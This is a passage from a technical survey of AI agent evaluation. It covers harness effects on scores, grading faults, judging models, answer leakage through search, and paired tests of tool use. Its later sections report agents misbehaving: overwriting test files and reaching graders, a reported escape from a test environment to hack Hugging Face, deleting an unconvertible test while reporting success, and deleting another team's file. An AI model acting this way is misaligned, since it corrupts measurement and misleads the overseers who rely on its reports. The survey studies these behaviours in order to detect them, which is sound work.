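Many of these comparisons don't include reruns to show how much scores vary when nothing changes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated some of the runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run typically changed 13% of outcomes, and so did switching the harness. Switching the model changed 26%.

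The 445 easier tasks gave 12 comparisons, one for each pair of the three harnesses with each of four models. In eight of them, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. The larger differences went in both directions, so the best harness can depend on the model. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, the model whose responses it cut short. On the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

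METR found no statistically significant difference in time horizon when it ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex instead of in its own general-purpose harnesses. Time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. Many people had suspected that METR underrated models by not testing them in the developers' products. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat METR's more elaborate harness in 14.5%.

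These results are reassuring about METR's harnesses, but they cover only two models from 2025, working without a human user. The products were designed for conversation, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a trial by offering further help, although no user was present. METR also tested the standard GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may suit Codex better.

Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. Across harnesses, Inkling's scores varied by 7.5 points, Kimi K3's by no more than 1.7 and GLM-5.3's by no more than 0.9. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, which left little room for improvement. Inkling had more room because it solved between 84% and 92%. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, despite similar scores.

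In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates were 0 to 8 points apart, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That ratio is probably much too high. Goose's total works out at fewer than 800 tokens per step, although a harness normally resends the instructions and history at every step. Goose may have recorded something closer to the final length of the conversation than the sum of all the calls. Vats and Golev used a different kind of record for Goose's total than for the other two, and they list differences in token accounting among the possible causes. Between OpenCode and OpenHands, which they counted in the same way, the ratio was 1.4 with one model and 1.8 with the other.

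The cost differences Liu and Han found are more typical. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, OpenCode 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent 800. But the harness that sends the least is not always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and it used the most tokens of the three because the history grew with every step.

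In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, with 8 models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. They ran each model in a common harness, Terminus-2, and in its developer's own harness. They then estimated how much each model and each harness added to the score, after adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark. The best and worst models differed by 45.1 points, 5.2 times the 8.7-point difference between the best and worst harnesses. These estimates come from the full collection. Harbor-Index itself is a selection of 82 hard tasks, on which the best agent scored 28.0%. The difference between harnesses is still larger than many of the gaps between adjacent entries on a leaderboard.

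### Splitting the variance

A variance decomposition puts the effects of model and harness on one scale. Let y be the score of model m in harness h on run r, averaged over the tasks. Wang and colleagues write it as

y_mhr = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhr

where μ is the average of all scores. The model effect α_m is how far the model's own average lies above or below μ, and the harness effect β_h is the same for the harness. The interaction γ_mh is how much better or worse the pair does than those two effects predict, and ε_mhr is the variation between reruns. If every model runs in every harness equally often, the sums of squares (SS) of these parts add up exactly:

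SS_total = SS_model + SS_harness + SS_interaction + SS_rerun

Wang and colleagues ran five open models in each of five harnesses, with three runs per pairing. The model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between model and harness for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues found nearly the opposite in a smaller experiment. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and averaged two runs.

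| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The harness averages span 10 points and the model averages less than 2. The formula attributes about 88% of the variance in these nine scores to the harness, 3% to the model and the rest to the interaction. The interaction is visible in the last column, where Kimi K2.6 scored 60.5 in the full harness, compared with the roughly 62 expected from its own average and the harness's. The researchers summarise the grid differently, reporting that the average variance across harnesses is 7.8 times the average variance across models.

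Zhang, Xu and colleagues' design made such a result likely. They chose three models that scored within a point of one another on a coding leaderboard, but their harnesses ranged from one with no retries and no shortening of the history to one that checked every step and could go back to an earlier state. Shi and colleagues did the reverse, with models ranging from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6 and four harnesses that were all in regular use. The ratios of 7.8 in favour of the harness and 5.2 in favour of the model are both correct for the agents tested, but neither applies to agents in general. Wang and colleagues' result also depended on which models were included. In their test of searching long patient histories, the model mattered more than the harness across all five models, but less when they kept only three.

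Shares of variance also depend on whether researchers analyse average scores or single trials. Dan and colleagues attribute 0.3% of the variance to the harness, compared with 12% in *MedicalHarness*, but the two studies agree much more closely than these figures suggest. Dan and colleagues analysed single passes and failures, where the task accounts for 32% of the variance and unexplained variation for 65%. Even the model, which clearly matters, accounts for only 2.7%. Leaving out the task and the unexplained part, the model accounts for about 80% of the remainder, and the harness and interaction together account for the other 20%. The same calculation for *MedicalHarness*, without reruns, gives 71% and 29%.

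The same data can also produce a large maximum gap and a small share of variance. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, Inkling had a 7.5-point gap, but the harness accounted for only 0.3% of the variance. The maximum reflects the one model with a problem, while the share averages over all the models. In a small test, the largest of many gaps is also likely to be partly due to luck. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time, while with 445 tasks, a difference of about 5 points would be significant 80% of the time.

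Together, the larger studies suggest that switching between two mature harnesses usually changes a capable model's score by a few points. Much larger effects tend to occur when the harness does not suit the task, the pairing of model and harness has a fault, or the model is weak enough to need the harness's help.

### A common harness or the best one for each model

Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models and the leading products to assess the frontier of capability. A standard harness prevents developers from gaining an advantage through better product engineering. Developers' own harnesses show more realistically what users can get, but the results then rank products rather than models. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% in Codex. Because the harnesses differ, these two scores alone cannot show how much of the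 gap is due to the models.

Choosing the best harness for each model brings only a small gain. Yao and colleagues chose a harness for each model on one set of tasks and tested the choice on others. Compared with a single shared harness, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points and left the average score almost unchanged. Testing on separate tasks is essential because picking the highest of several noisy scores produces an apparent gain even when the harnesses are equally good. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the top scorer among seven equally good harnesses will on average score 2 points above its true level.

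The main danger of a common harness is a broken pairing, such as Kimi K3 and Codex on multimodal tasks. A sensible compromise is Shi and colleagues' design, in which each model runs both in a shared harness and in its developer's own. If the two scores are close, the choice of harness probably matters little for that model. If they are far apart, the evaluator should publish both and look for the cause. Zhang, Xu and colleagues likewise regard two models in two harnesses as the minimum for separating the effects, and Liu and Han would add a rerun, without which nobody can tell a small harness effect from noise. (Whether a whole ranking would survive new harnesses is a harder question, which needs many more runs.)

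At $35.28 per task, a single run of Claude Fable 5.2 on MKA's 200 tasks costs about $7,000. Adding a second harness and running each one twice would bring the total to about $28,000. An evaluator who cannot afford that can run the extra trials on a random sample of the tasks, which will at least reveal whether the model works very badly with one of the harnesses.

A buyer can save money by testing only the harness it will use, but a safety evaluator has to look for the strongest one.

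Reading the logs is often the quickest way to explain a gap in scores. METR examined tasks on which the commercial harnesses had done much worse than its own and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard used a language model to search its logs and found agents that had looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, instead of solving the task.

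Wang and colleagues found from their logs that many score gaps between harnesses had little to do with the quality of the answers. On clinical calculations and searches of patient histories, they compared only the questions that a model had answered in every harness. In eight of ten cases, the model's scores on those questions differed by 2 to 6 points between harnesses, while the share of trials that produced any answer differed by up to 54 points. In one harness, Qwen3.6 ran out of time in 50 of 96 calculation trials. Evaluators should therefore publish the share of trials that end without an answer next to the score, because a longer time limit or a better stopping rule may be enough to fix those trials.

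## Grading results and detecting shortcuts

When a trial ends, a verifier decides whether the agent did the task. It can compare the answer with a key, inspect what the agent changed, ask another model to apply a rubric (a written list of requirements), or compare the agent's steps with a reference run. Each method is prone to different errors. Tools also sometimes let an agent pass without doing the work.

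### Grading faults in ten popular benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues applied their Agentic Benchmark Checklist and found that such mistakes are common even in well-known tests. The first part of the checklist, on task validity, includes whether the tools work, whether every trial starts from a clean state and whether the agent can access the answers. The second, on outcome validity, has separate items for each grading method. The third, on reporting, includes whether the developers disclose known flaws and measure their effect.

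The researchers drew up the checklist after studying 17 benchmarks, then applied it to ten: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting. The table lists newly found faults whose effect the researchers measured.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving any task |
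| τ-bench, airline tasks | The verifier passes an agent that does nothing or prints the whole database | Useless agents score 38% to 40% |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Test inputs vary in their values but not in shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The verifier ignores extra text and sometimes accepts an empty reply | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
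| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the designers wrote the checking scripts | Scores up to 28 points too low |

These effects differ in kind. The SWE-Lancer and τ-bench figures are scores that a deliberately useless agent could get, so they do not mean that published scores were inflated by that much. The OSWorld figure comes from a real agent, but it looks like an upper limit. The changes broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks, or 28%, so the agent could have lost 28 points only if it had completed all 13.

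Even infrequent grading errors can change a ranking. Earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite found that agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without correctly fixing the code. As a result, 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

### Exact answers

Exact matching works when the answer is a number, a name or a short phrase. It takes little compute and gives consistent results, but it can reject a correct answer because of its form, such as "0.0395 litres" where the key has "39.5 ml". In one analysis cited by Zhu and colleagues, unstated assumptions about answer format lowered scores by 5.3%. Evaluators can find these errors by checking a sample of failed trials for answers that a person would accept. Stating the required format in the task prevents most of them.

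A looser rule accepts any response that contains the key. It passes "not 39.5 ml", as well as a response that lists every possible answer. In τ-bench, the key for 2% of the airline tasks is text from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes them. That agent scores 40% on the airline tasks, and the other 38 points come from the impossible tasks. Running a few useless agents before the real ones, such as one that replies with nothing and one that replies with everything, is a quick way to find such faults. If either scores well above zero, the verifier needs repair.

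### The state left behind

For tasks that change something, the verifier can check the records instead of the agent's account. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a customer wants a request for a quiet room added to a hotel booking. The agent finds the booking and reports that it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty.

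ThinkingBox is software for running such tests and comes with 507 tasks in five business domains. Every trial starts with the same records, and the agent can change them only through the tools provided, so the agent must have caused any difference at the end. In the hotel task, the verifier computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the final database and compares it with the hash of the expected one. This comparison catches side effects too, such as a change to somebody else's booking. The agent must also tell the customer that the hotel cannot guarantee the room. Because it could phrase this in many ways, ThinkingBox uses a judging model to answer a yes-or-no question for this requirement only.

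Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each task, and the best, GPT-5.4, passed 65.4% of its trials. On average, 77.5% of failed trials involved a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. In another 12.1%, the agent made a change that went through but was wrong, and in 2.5% it never attempted the change. A grader without access to the records could easily miss the last two kinds of failure if the agent's closing message sounded confident.

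A state check can be too strict. The quiet-room request is free text, so an agent that wrote "lifts" where the expected record has "elevators" would produce a different hash and could fail despite doing the job. Other checks are too shallow. In CVE-Bench, where agents attack websites with known weaknesses, one verifier searched the database log for a certain command without checking that it had run. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated performance by 32.5%.

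Odd patterns in the results often reveal grading faults. If every agent fails an easy task, the verifier may be broken, and if agents pass only the hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut. A more direct test is to run the verifier on a known correct solution, then on different solutions that are also correct.

### Rubrics and judging models

Reports and slide decks rarely have a single correct form. A model can grade them against a rubric, but the scores then depend heavily on which model does the grading.

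MiroMind's *MiroEval* (2026) tests 13 systems that search the web and write research reports. It has 100 tasks, 30 of which include images, PDFs or other files. For each task, a model writes weighted criteria, and a judging model scores the report from 0 to 10 on each one. Models also check the report's factual claims and grade the research behind it.

Replacing MiroEval's GPT judge with Gemini raised overall scores on the 70 text-only tasks by 13 to 17 points. The best and worst systems were 17.3 points apart under the GPT judge, so changing the judge moved scores about as much as switching from the worst system to the best. The ranking of systems did not change. Repeating the grading with the same judge moved scores by less than a point, and rewording its instructions moved them by less than two. A MiroEval score therefore means little without the name of the judging model, but the ranking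 appears much more stable.

Simple arithmetic shows why a ranking can survive an inaccurate judge. Suppose the judge wrongly fails a share m of the good trials and wrongly passes a share f of the bad ones. An agent with a true success rate p then receives the score

p̂ = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If m and f are both 10%, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time scores 26%, and one that succeeds 60% of the time scores 58%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 32 because the judge's errors multiply every gap by 1 − m − f.

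This holds only if the judge makes the same errors for every agent, which would not be true of a judge that favours models from its own family. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for this on 38 professional dialogues in which Claude Opus 4.6 played the user and graded the result. They reran three models with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as both user and judge. Opus came first every time, and its lead was no larger under its own judging (2.6 points) than under GPT-5.4 (2.6) or Gemini (5.3). MiroMind has a similar conflict of interest, because its systems took first and third place in MiroEval. Five experts who ranked ten of the systems chose the same top three in the same order, though they looked at only five tasks.

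Evaluators often validate a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. In *ClawBench* (2026), a test of everyday online tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human reviewers on 85.0% to 93.5% of verdicts, depending on the agent. Agreement rates can make a judge look more accurate than it is. If an agent succeeds on only 10% of the tasks, a judge that marks every trial as a failure will agree with people 90% of the time. Reporting wrong passes and wrong failures separately avoids this problem and gives the values of f and m.

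Judges also overlook things that are clearly visible. Claw-Eval has 300 tasks and keeps three records of each trial: the agent's conversation with its tool calls, the logs of the services it used, and a snapshot of the final environment. Scripts check the agent's actions against a list of forbidden ones, and any match sets the trial's score to zero.

Ye and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash grade more than 2,000 of these trials from the conversation, the tool calls and the grader's source code, but without the logs or snapshots. It missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full system had found and 15 of the 118 problems in recovering from errors. With only 27 safety violations, the true miss rate for them could be anywhere between about 28% and 63%. When the researchers added the logs, the judge still missed the same 12 violations and also raised two false alarms. It could not reliably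 apply the rule to the evidence, and it sometimes justified the agent's violations. A script should check any requirement that can be written as an exact rule, even when a judging model has all the evidence.

### Comparing the steps

Some benchmarks grade the agent's steps as well as its result. Agent-X, a set of visual tasks for agents, rates the correctness and coherence of each reasoning step and the use of tools. M3-Bench pairs each of the agent's tool calls with the most similar call in a reference run. Unlike a grade for the result alone, these methods can show where a trial went wrong.

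A reference run is a limited standard for grading because it shows only one way to do the task. In Microsoft's hotel example, the reference has four calls: look up the booking, look up the customer's profile, change the booking and close the support ticket. The profile lookup is unnecessary, so a good agent may skip it. A verifier that requires the exact sequence would fail that agent, and one that counts matching calls would give it 75%, even though it did the task perfectly. An evaluator can find such cases by looking for trials that pass the state check but have low step scores. Microsoft grades tool calls only when a task requires or forbids a particular action.

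MiroEval grades the research process without a reference run. Among other things, it checks whether a report's main conclusions trace back to the recorded research. On text-only tasks, scores for this check ranged from 36.8 out of 100 for Doubao to 63.3 for the best system. Scores for the reverse check, whether the findings reached the report, were much higher, up to 87.0. A low traceability score does not prove that the system invented its conclusions, because commercial products may not log every step, but evaluators can use the result to decide which claims to check first.

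### Answers on the open web

An agent with a search engine may find the answer key instead of working out the answer, as some agents in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs tried to do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* by running Tongyi Deep Research, an open research agent, on six sets of medical questions.

The researchers looked for leaks at three levels of severity. In the mildest, the search results include sites that host benchmarks or exam questions, which the researchers detected from the web addresses. In the next, a page the agent opens contains the question, which they detected by measuring the longest stretch of text the two share. In the most severe, the page also contains the answer, which they used a judging model to detect. On a question set that people had checked by hand, the judging model found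 83% of the answer leaks and raised no false alarms.

The agent saw the answers to 24% of the questions from MedMCQA, a collection from Indian medical entrance exams. It also saw the answers to 8% of MMLU's medical questions and between 1% and 3% of the questions in each of the other four sets. It answered about 95% of the leaked MedMCQA questions correctly. Web search raised its MedMCQA score by about 15 points, from 72.5% to 87.3%. The leaks account for roughly 3 to 5 of those points, depending on how well the agent would have done on the leaked questions without seeing the answers, and the rest of the gain is probably genuine.

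Wang and colleagues put the largest score inflation at 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's overall score and its score on questions for which no suspicious sites came up. But the agent saw the answer to only three of the 149 questions (2%), so the gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty.

The share of leaked questions is also a poor guide to how much leakage inflates a score when the model already knows the material. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without. Limiting an agent to reputable sources does not always prevent leakage. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated collections such as PubMed, a database of medical papers, had no leaks on MedQA but a leakage rate of 78% on questions built from PubMed articles.

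Wang and colleagues recommend that all agents search the same closed collection of documents. This stops the leaks, but the test then can't measure how well agents find things on the open web. An evaluator who wants to measure that should at least save the address and text of every page the agent opens and run the same questions without search.

### Access to the grader and false reports of success

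An agent that can run code may be able to access the grader. In SWE-Lancer, the agent could change the test files, and an early version of KernelBench left the correct results in the processor's memory. Benchmarks can prevent this by keeping the answers and the grading code away from the agent. Claw-Eval adds them only after the trial ends. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, the agent in ThinkingBox sees only its tools and messages, not the checks. Comparing the grading files before and after each trial also reveals tampering.

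Isolation can fail, however. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face in search of the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. For agents this capable, an evaluator has to monitor network traffic from outside the environment as well as restrict it from within.

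Agents also present unfinished work as finished. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, the agent reported that it had converted a set of software tests, but it had deleted one it could not convert. The remaining tests may all pass after such a deletion, so a verifier should run its own copy of the tests or at least confirm that none are missing.

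### Measuring how often agents cheat

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, counts a trial as cheating if the model goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules prohibit. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cheating in which an agent relies on information that the designers did not intend it to have and that would not be available in the real setting. Under that definition, an agent can normally look up a programming manual but can't download the published patch for the bug it was asked to fix.

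Both institutes have a language model read the logs, because there are too many for people. People at NIST then confirmed each case it reported. Both warn that the model may miss cases, so their counts are probably too low. If the evaluator has tested the monitor on known examples, a rough correction is

true cases ≈ flagged cases × precision / recall

where precision is the share of flagged cases that are real and recall is the share of real cases that the monitor flags. With a precision of 100% and a recall of 83%, ten flagged trials suggest about twelve real ones. The correction is still likely to fall short, because the known examples tend to be the ones that are easy to recognise.

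Another approach is to plant loopholes in the tasks. Efroni's *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this with command-line tasks, using loopholes designed so that a program can detect when an agent exploits one. This removes the need for a judging model, but it measures only how agents respond to the planted loopholes. An agent that ignores those may still exploit one that nobody anticipated.

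The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design in more detail. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one run, an agent that had to free space on a shared system deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was using.

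Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The largest differences are clearly real, but the smallest may be due to chance. If each model had five runs of a single variant per scenario, it would have 125 runs, and 0.8% of those is one run. Even with several times as many runs, only a few would separate Astra from GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated in 1.1%.

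The rates apply to Gray Swan's own private scenarios. A model may cheat much more or less often on another benchmark, depending on what shortcuts are available, but the rates still help evaluators decide where to look for cheating. An evaluator comparing Astra with Gemini 3.8 Flash on a new test should read the logs of both models' successful trials, and may find that many of Flash's do not count.

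## Measuring how much the tools add

An agent that calls a tool and then answers correctly may not have needed the tool. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a trial in which an agent has to name the material of a glove in a street-food photo. The agent writes and runs a short Python program before answering, but the program only loads the same photo and displays it again, without cropping or enlarging it. A model with no tools answers correctly on its first try. Anyone who counted tool calls in successful trials could easily credit a tool that added nothing.

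### The paired test

A paired test avoids this mistake by having the same model attempt every problem twice, once with tools and once without. Each problem then has one of four outcomes.

| | Right without tools | Wrong without tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with tools** | Both right | Repaired |
| **Wrong with tools** | Spoiled | Both wrong |

The score with tools is the share of problems in "both right" plus the share in "repaired". The score without tools is "both right" plus "spoiled". Subtracting one from the other gives

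net gain = repaired − spoiled

Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 problems both with and without tools, 12 only with tools, and 8 only without them. Tools raise its score from 58 to 62, but it could reach 70 if it didn't use them on those last 8. An agent that gained four problems with tools and lost none would show the same improvement but have less to learn about when to call a tool.

The repaired share is misleading on its own because agents don't give the same answer every time. If an agent solves a problem with probability p whether or not it has tools, the problem will look repaired with probability p(1 − p) and spoiled with the same probability. At p = 0.8, a useless tool would seem to repair 16% of problems and spoil another 16%. These chance changes cancel out on average in the net gain but make it less precise. With R repaired and S spoiled problems out of n, the standard error of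 a small net gain is about √(R + S)/n.

### Two agents with almost no net gain

Guo and colleagues ran this test on DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two open agents that write code to edit an image or do a calculation. They compared five settings on 15 benchmarks in four families: real-world scenes, reading text in images, charts, and mathematics with diagrams.

| Setting | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
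| Tool-enabled | Ran the agent as its developers released it |
| Tool-free | Ran the same agent with a prompt that forbids code and asks for reasoning in text |
| Pure-text reasoner | Trained a separate model on data from DeepEyesV2's source pool, with the tool calls removed |
| Call only | Kept the agent's tool call but replaced the result with an empty placeholder |
| Result only | Kept the result but deleted the call |

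The next table compares the tool-enabled and tool-free settings on the problems where the agent called a tool.

| Agent | Problems with a call | Both right | Both wrong | Repaired | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2 | 28,144 | 52.3% | 29.0% | 9.3% | 9.4% | −0.1 |
| Thyme | 804 | 71.3% | 20.3% | 4.5% | 4.0% | +0.5 |

DeepEyesV2 called a tool on nearly every problem. Tools corrected about 2,600 of its wrong answers and turned about as many right answers wrong, so it scored 61.6% with tools and 61.7% without. If the problems are independent, the 95% interval for its net gain is about half a point either way, which rules out a sizeable average benefit. Thyme called a tool on about 3% of the problems. Tools corrected 36 wrong answers and turned 32 right answers wrong, and with so few changes the net gain could be anywhere from about −1.5 to +2.5 points.

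Thyme's results differ by kind of task, which its average doesn't show. On the 123 mathematics problems where it called a tool, it repaired 27 and spoiled four, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. When Guo and colleagues used the pure-text reasoner as the comparison instead, Thyme repaired 28 and spoiled 11. On real-world scenes, it repaired seven problems and spoiled 16. Thyme's tools may therefore help with calculation but have no effect, or do some harm, on problems involving photos.

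Tools also affected how much the agents wrote. DeepEyesV2 generated more tokens with tools on all nine benchmarks outside mathematics, but fewer on five of the six mathematics benchmarks. On MathVision, a set of competition-style problems, it used 904 tokens per problem with tools and 1,626 without, and scored almost the same. The pure-text reasoner scored slightly higher with 541 tokens, so DeepEyesV2's wordiness when it can't write code may explain much of the reduction.

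These results are limited because both agents are small by current standards, and the pure-text reasoner started from a 7-billion-parameter model. Many of the benchmarks also contain questions that a model can answer by looking at the image once, which leaves little for tools to add. Finally, the tool-free setting prevents an agent from using the tools it was trained with. This should exaggerate the benefit of tools, so it cannot explain why DeepEyesV2 gained nothing from them.

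### The tool-only solved set

Even if tools produce no net gain, they could still let an agent solve problems that were otherwise out of its reach. The tool-only solved set, which measures this benefit, consists of the problems that an agent solves with tools and that no comparable run without tools solves. Guo and colleagues found that at least one of the tool-free agent and the pure-text reasoner solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved with tools. The tool-only solved set was therefore 6.8% of DeepEyesV2's successes with tools and 4.0% of Thyme's.

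This set shrinks as the evaluator includes more runs without tools, because each extra run solves a few problems that the others missed. If Guo and colleagues had used only the tool-free agent, DeepEyesV2's set would have been about 15% instead of 6.8%.

Across all the benchmarks, Thyme called a tool on at most 36 of the roughly 680 problems in its tool-only set. The rest are in the set because Thyme answered them correctly when it was free to use tools and incorrectly when the prompt forbade them. On LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning about images, Thyme never called a tool, yet 14.4% of the problems it solved count as tool-only. Counting only problems with a tool call would shrink the set from 4.0% of Thyme's successes to 0.2% or less.

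The same correction would hardly change DeepEyesV2's set, because that agent almost always calls a tool. Its set was largest on MathVision, at 25.7% of the problems it solved, but lucky answers are also least likely to recur on hard problems. A second run with tools would show how many problems the agent solves once and then misses under the same conditions. Guo and colleagues repeated their evaluations and found that scores moved by at most 1.3 points, but an average can stay stable even when many individual results change.

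### Whether the agent used what the tool returned

Guo and colleagues used the call-only and result-only settings to test which part of a tool call affects the answer. They measured how often the agent's answers in each setting matched the full tool-enabled run in being right or wrong. For DeepEyesV2, keeping only the call gave the closest match in all four families, with agreement between 83% and 94%. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, the agent scored 88.1% with the full process, 87.1% with only the call and 80.2% with only the result. The result-only score was lower than the 83.3% it scored without tools.

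DeepEyesV2 may have learned the habit of calling tools without learning to use what they return. But the call-only setting removes only the execution of the agent's code, and the code itself can contain much of the reasoning. For example, a program that adds up the bars of a chart lists their heights, so the model may be able to finish the sum without seeing the output.

For Thyme, keeping only the result gave a slightly closer match than keeping only the call, but Thyme called tools so rarely that this small difference means little. On mathematics, the result-only setting disagreed with the full run on about 10% of problems, although Thyme called a tool on fewer than 1% of them. Nearly all of that disagreement must come from variation between runs or another difference in the setup.

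Guo and colleagues also used Qwen3-VL-30B to judge from the logs whether each tool output was new, correct and properly used. People checked 40% of its labels and broadly agreed with them. When a call was labelled a genuine contribution, the tool-free agent had also solved the problem 59.7% of the time for DeepEyesV2 and 79.4% of the time for Thyme. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, 95% of Thyme's calls were labelled genuine contributions, but tools had corrected the agent's answer on just one of the 363 problems. Finding out whether an agent needed a tool therefore requires running it without the tool, even when the log shows that the tool returned useful information.

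Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested the effect of the returned image more directly. They studied agents that crop and enlarge parts of a picture, and measured how strongly the model preferred the correct option at each step. Let g be the probability the model gives the correct option minus the probability it gives the most likely wrong one. The researchers measured g before a call, after the crop the agent had asked for, and after a crop of the same shape from elsewhere in the picture. They define the contribution of the image content, the "visual evidence gain", as

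VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_wrong − g_before) = g_real − g_wrong

On V*, a test of finding small details in large photos, the real crop raised g by an average of 0.412 for DeepEyes, the predecessor of DeepEyesV2, and the wrong crop raised it by 0.359. Most of DeepEyes's added confidence therefore came from making a call, regardless of what it returned. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the real crop raised g by 0.200 and the wrong crop by 0.001, so this model was clearly using the returned image. But in 64% of its calls, g was already above 0.95, so the crop could add almost nothing.

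Replacing every image crop in a trial with a wrong one shows how much an agent relies on its tools, which can differ greatly from how much they improve its score. When Wang and colleagues did this to Mini-o3, its V* score fell from 87.8% to 23.6%. The model often detected that a crop didn't match its request and tried again, and it reached the limit on tool calls in 85% of trials. It scored 82.3% without tools, so working tools added 5.5 points, far less than the 64 points it lost when the crops were wrong.

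### Where tools make a larger difference

Wang and colleagues also compared six open models with and without tools on five visual benchmarks. Tools raised the score in 20 of the 30 comparisons, lowered it in seven and left it unchanged in three. The effects ranged from −3.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a set of real-world photos, to +21.3 for Mini-o3 on VisualProbe, a visual search test. Mini-o3's developers also created VisualProbe, so the test may favor their agent. But Qwen3-VL-8B also gained 11.7 points on it, which suggests that enlarging the image helps answer the questions.

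As in AgentVista, the benefit of a tool can depend on the model family. *Beyond Seeing* (Guo, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisualToolBench, a set of 1,204 open-ended tasks that may require cropping, editing or enhancing an image. About half are conversations with several turns. OpenAI's models benefited from a variety of image operations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did not improve. The best model at the time, GPT-5 with extended reasoning, passed only 18.68% of the tasks.

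Developers sometimes publish two scores for a model, one with tools and one without. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April as the company's most capable model to date. The model was tested both ways on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions, some with images. A summary of the results, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, a page reader and code execution. On that many questions, a 7.9-point difference is too large to be chance. It means that tools corrected about 200 more answers than they made wrong.

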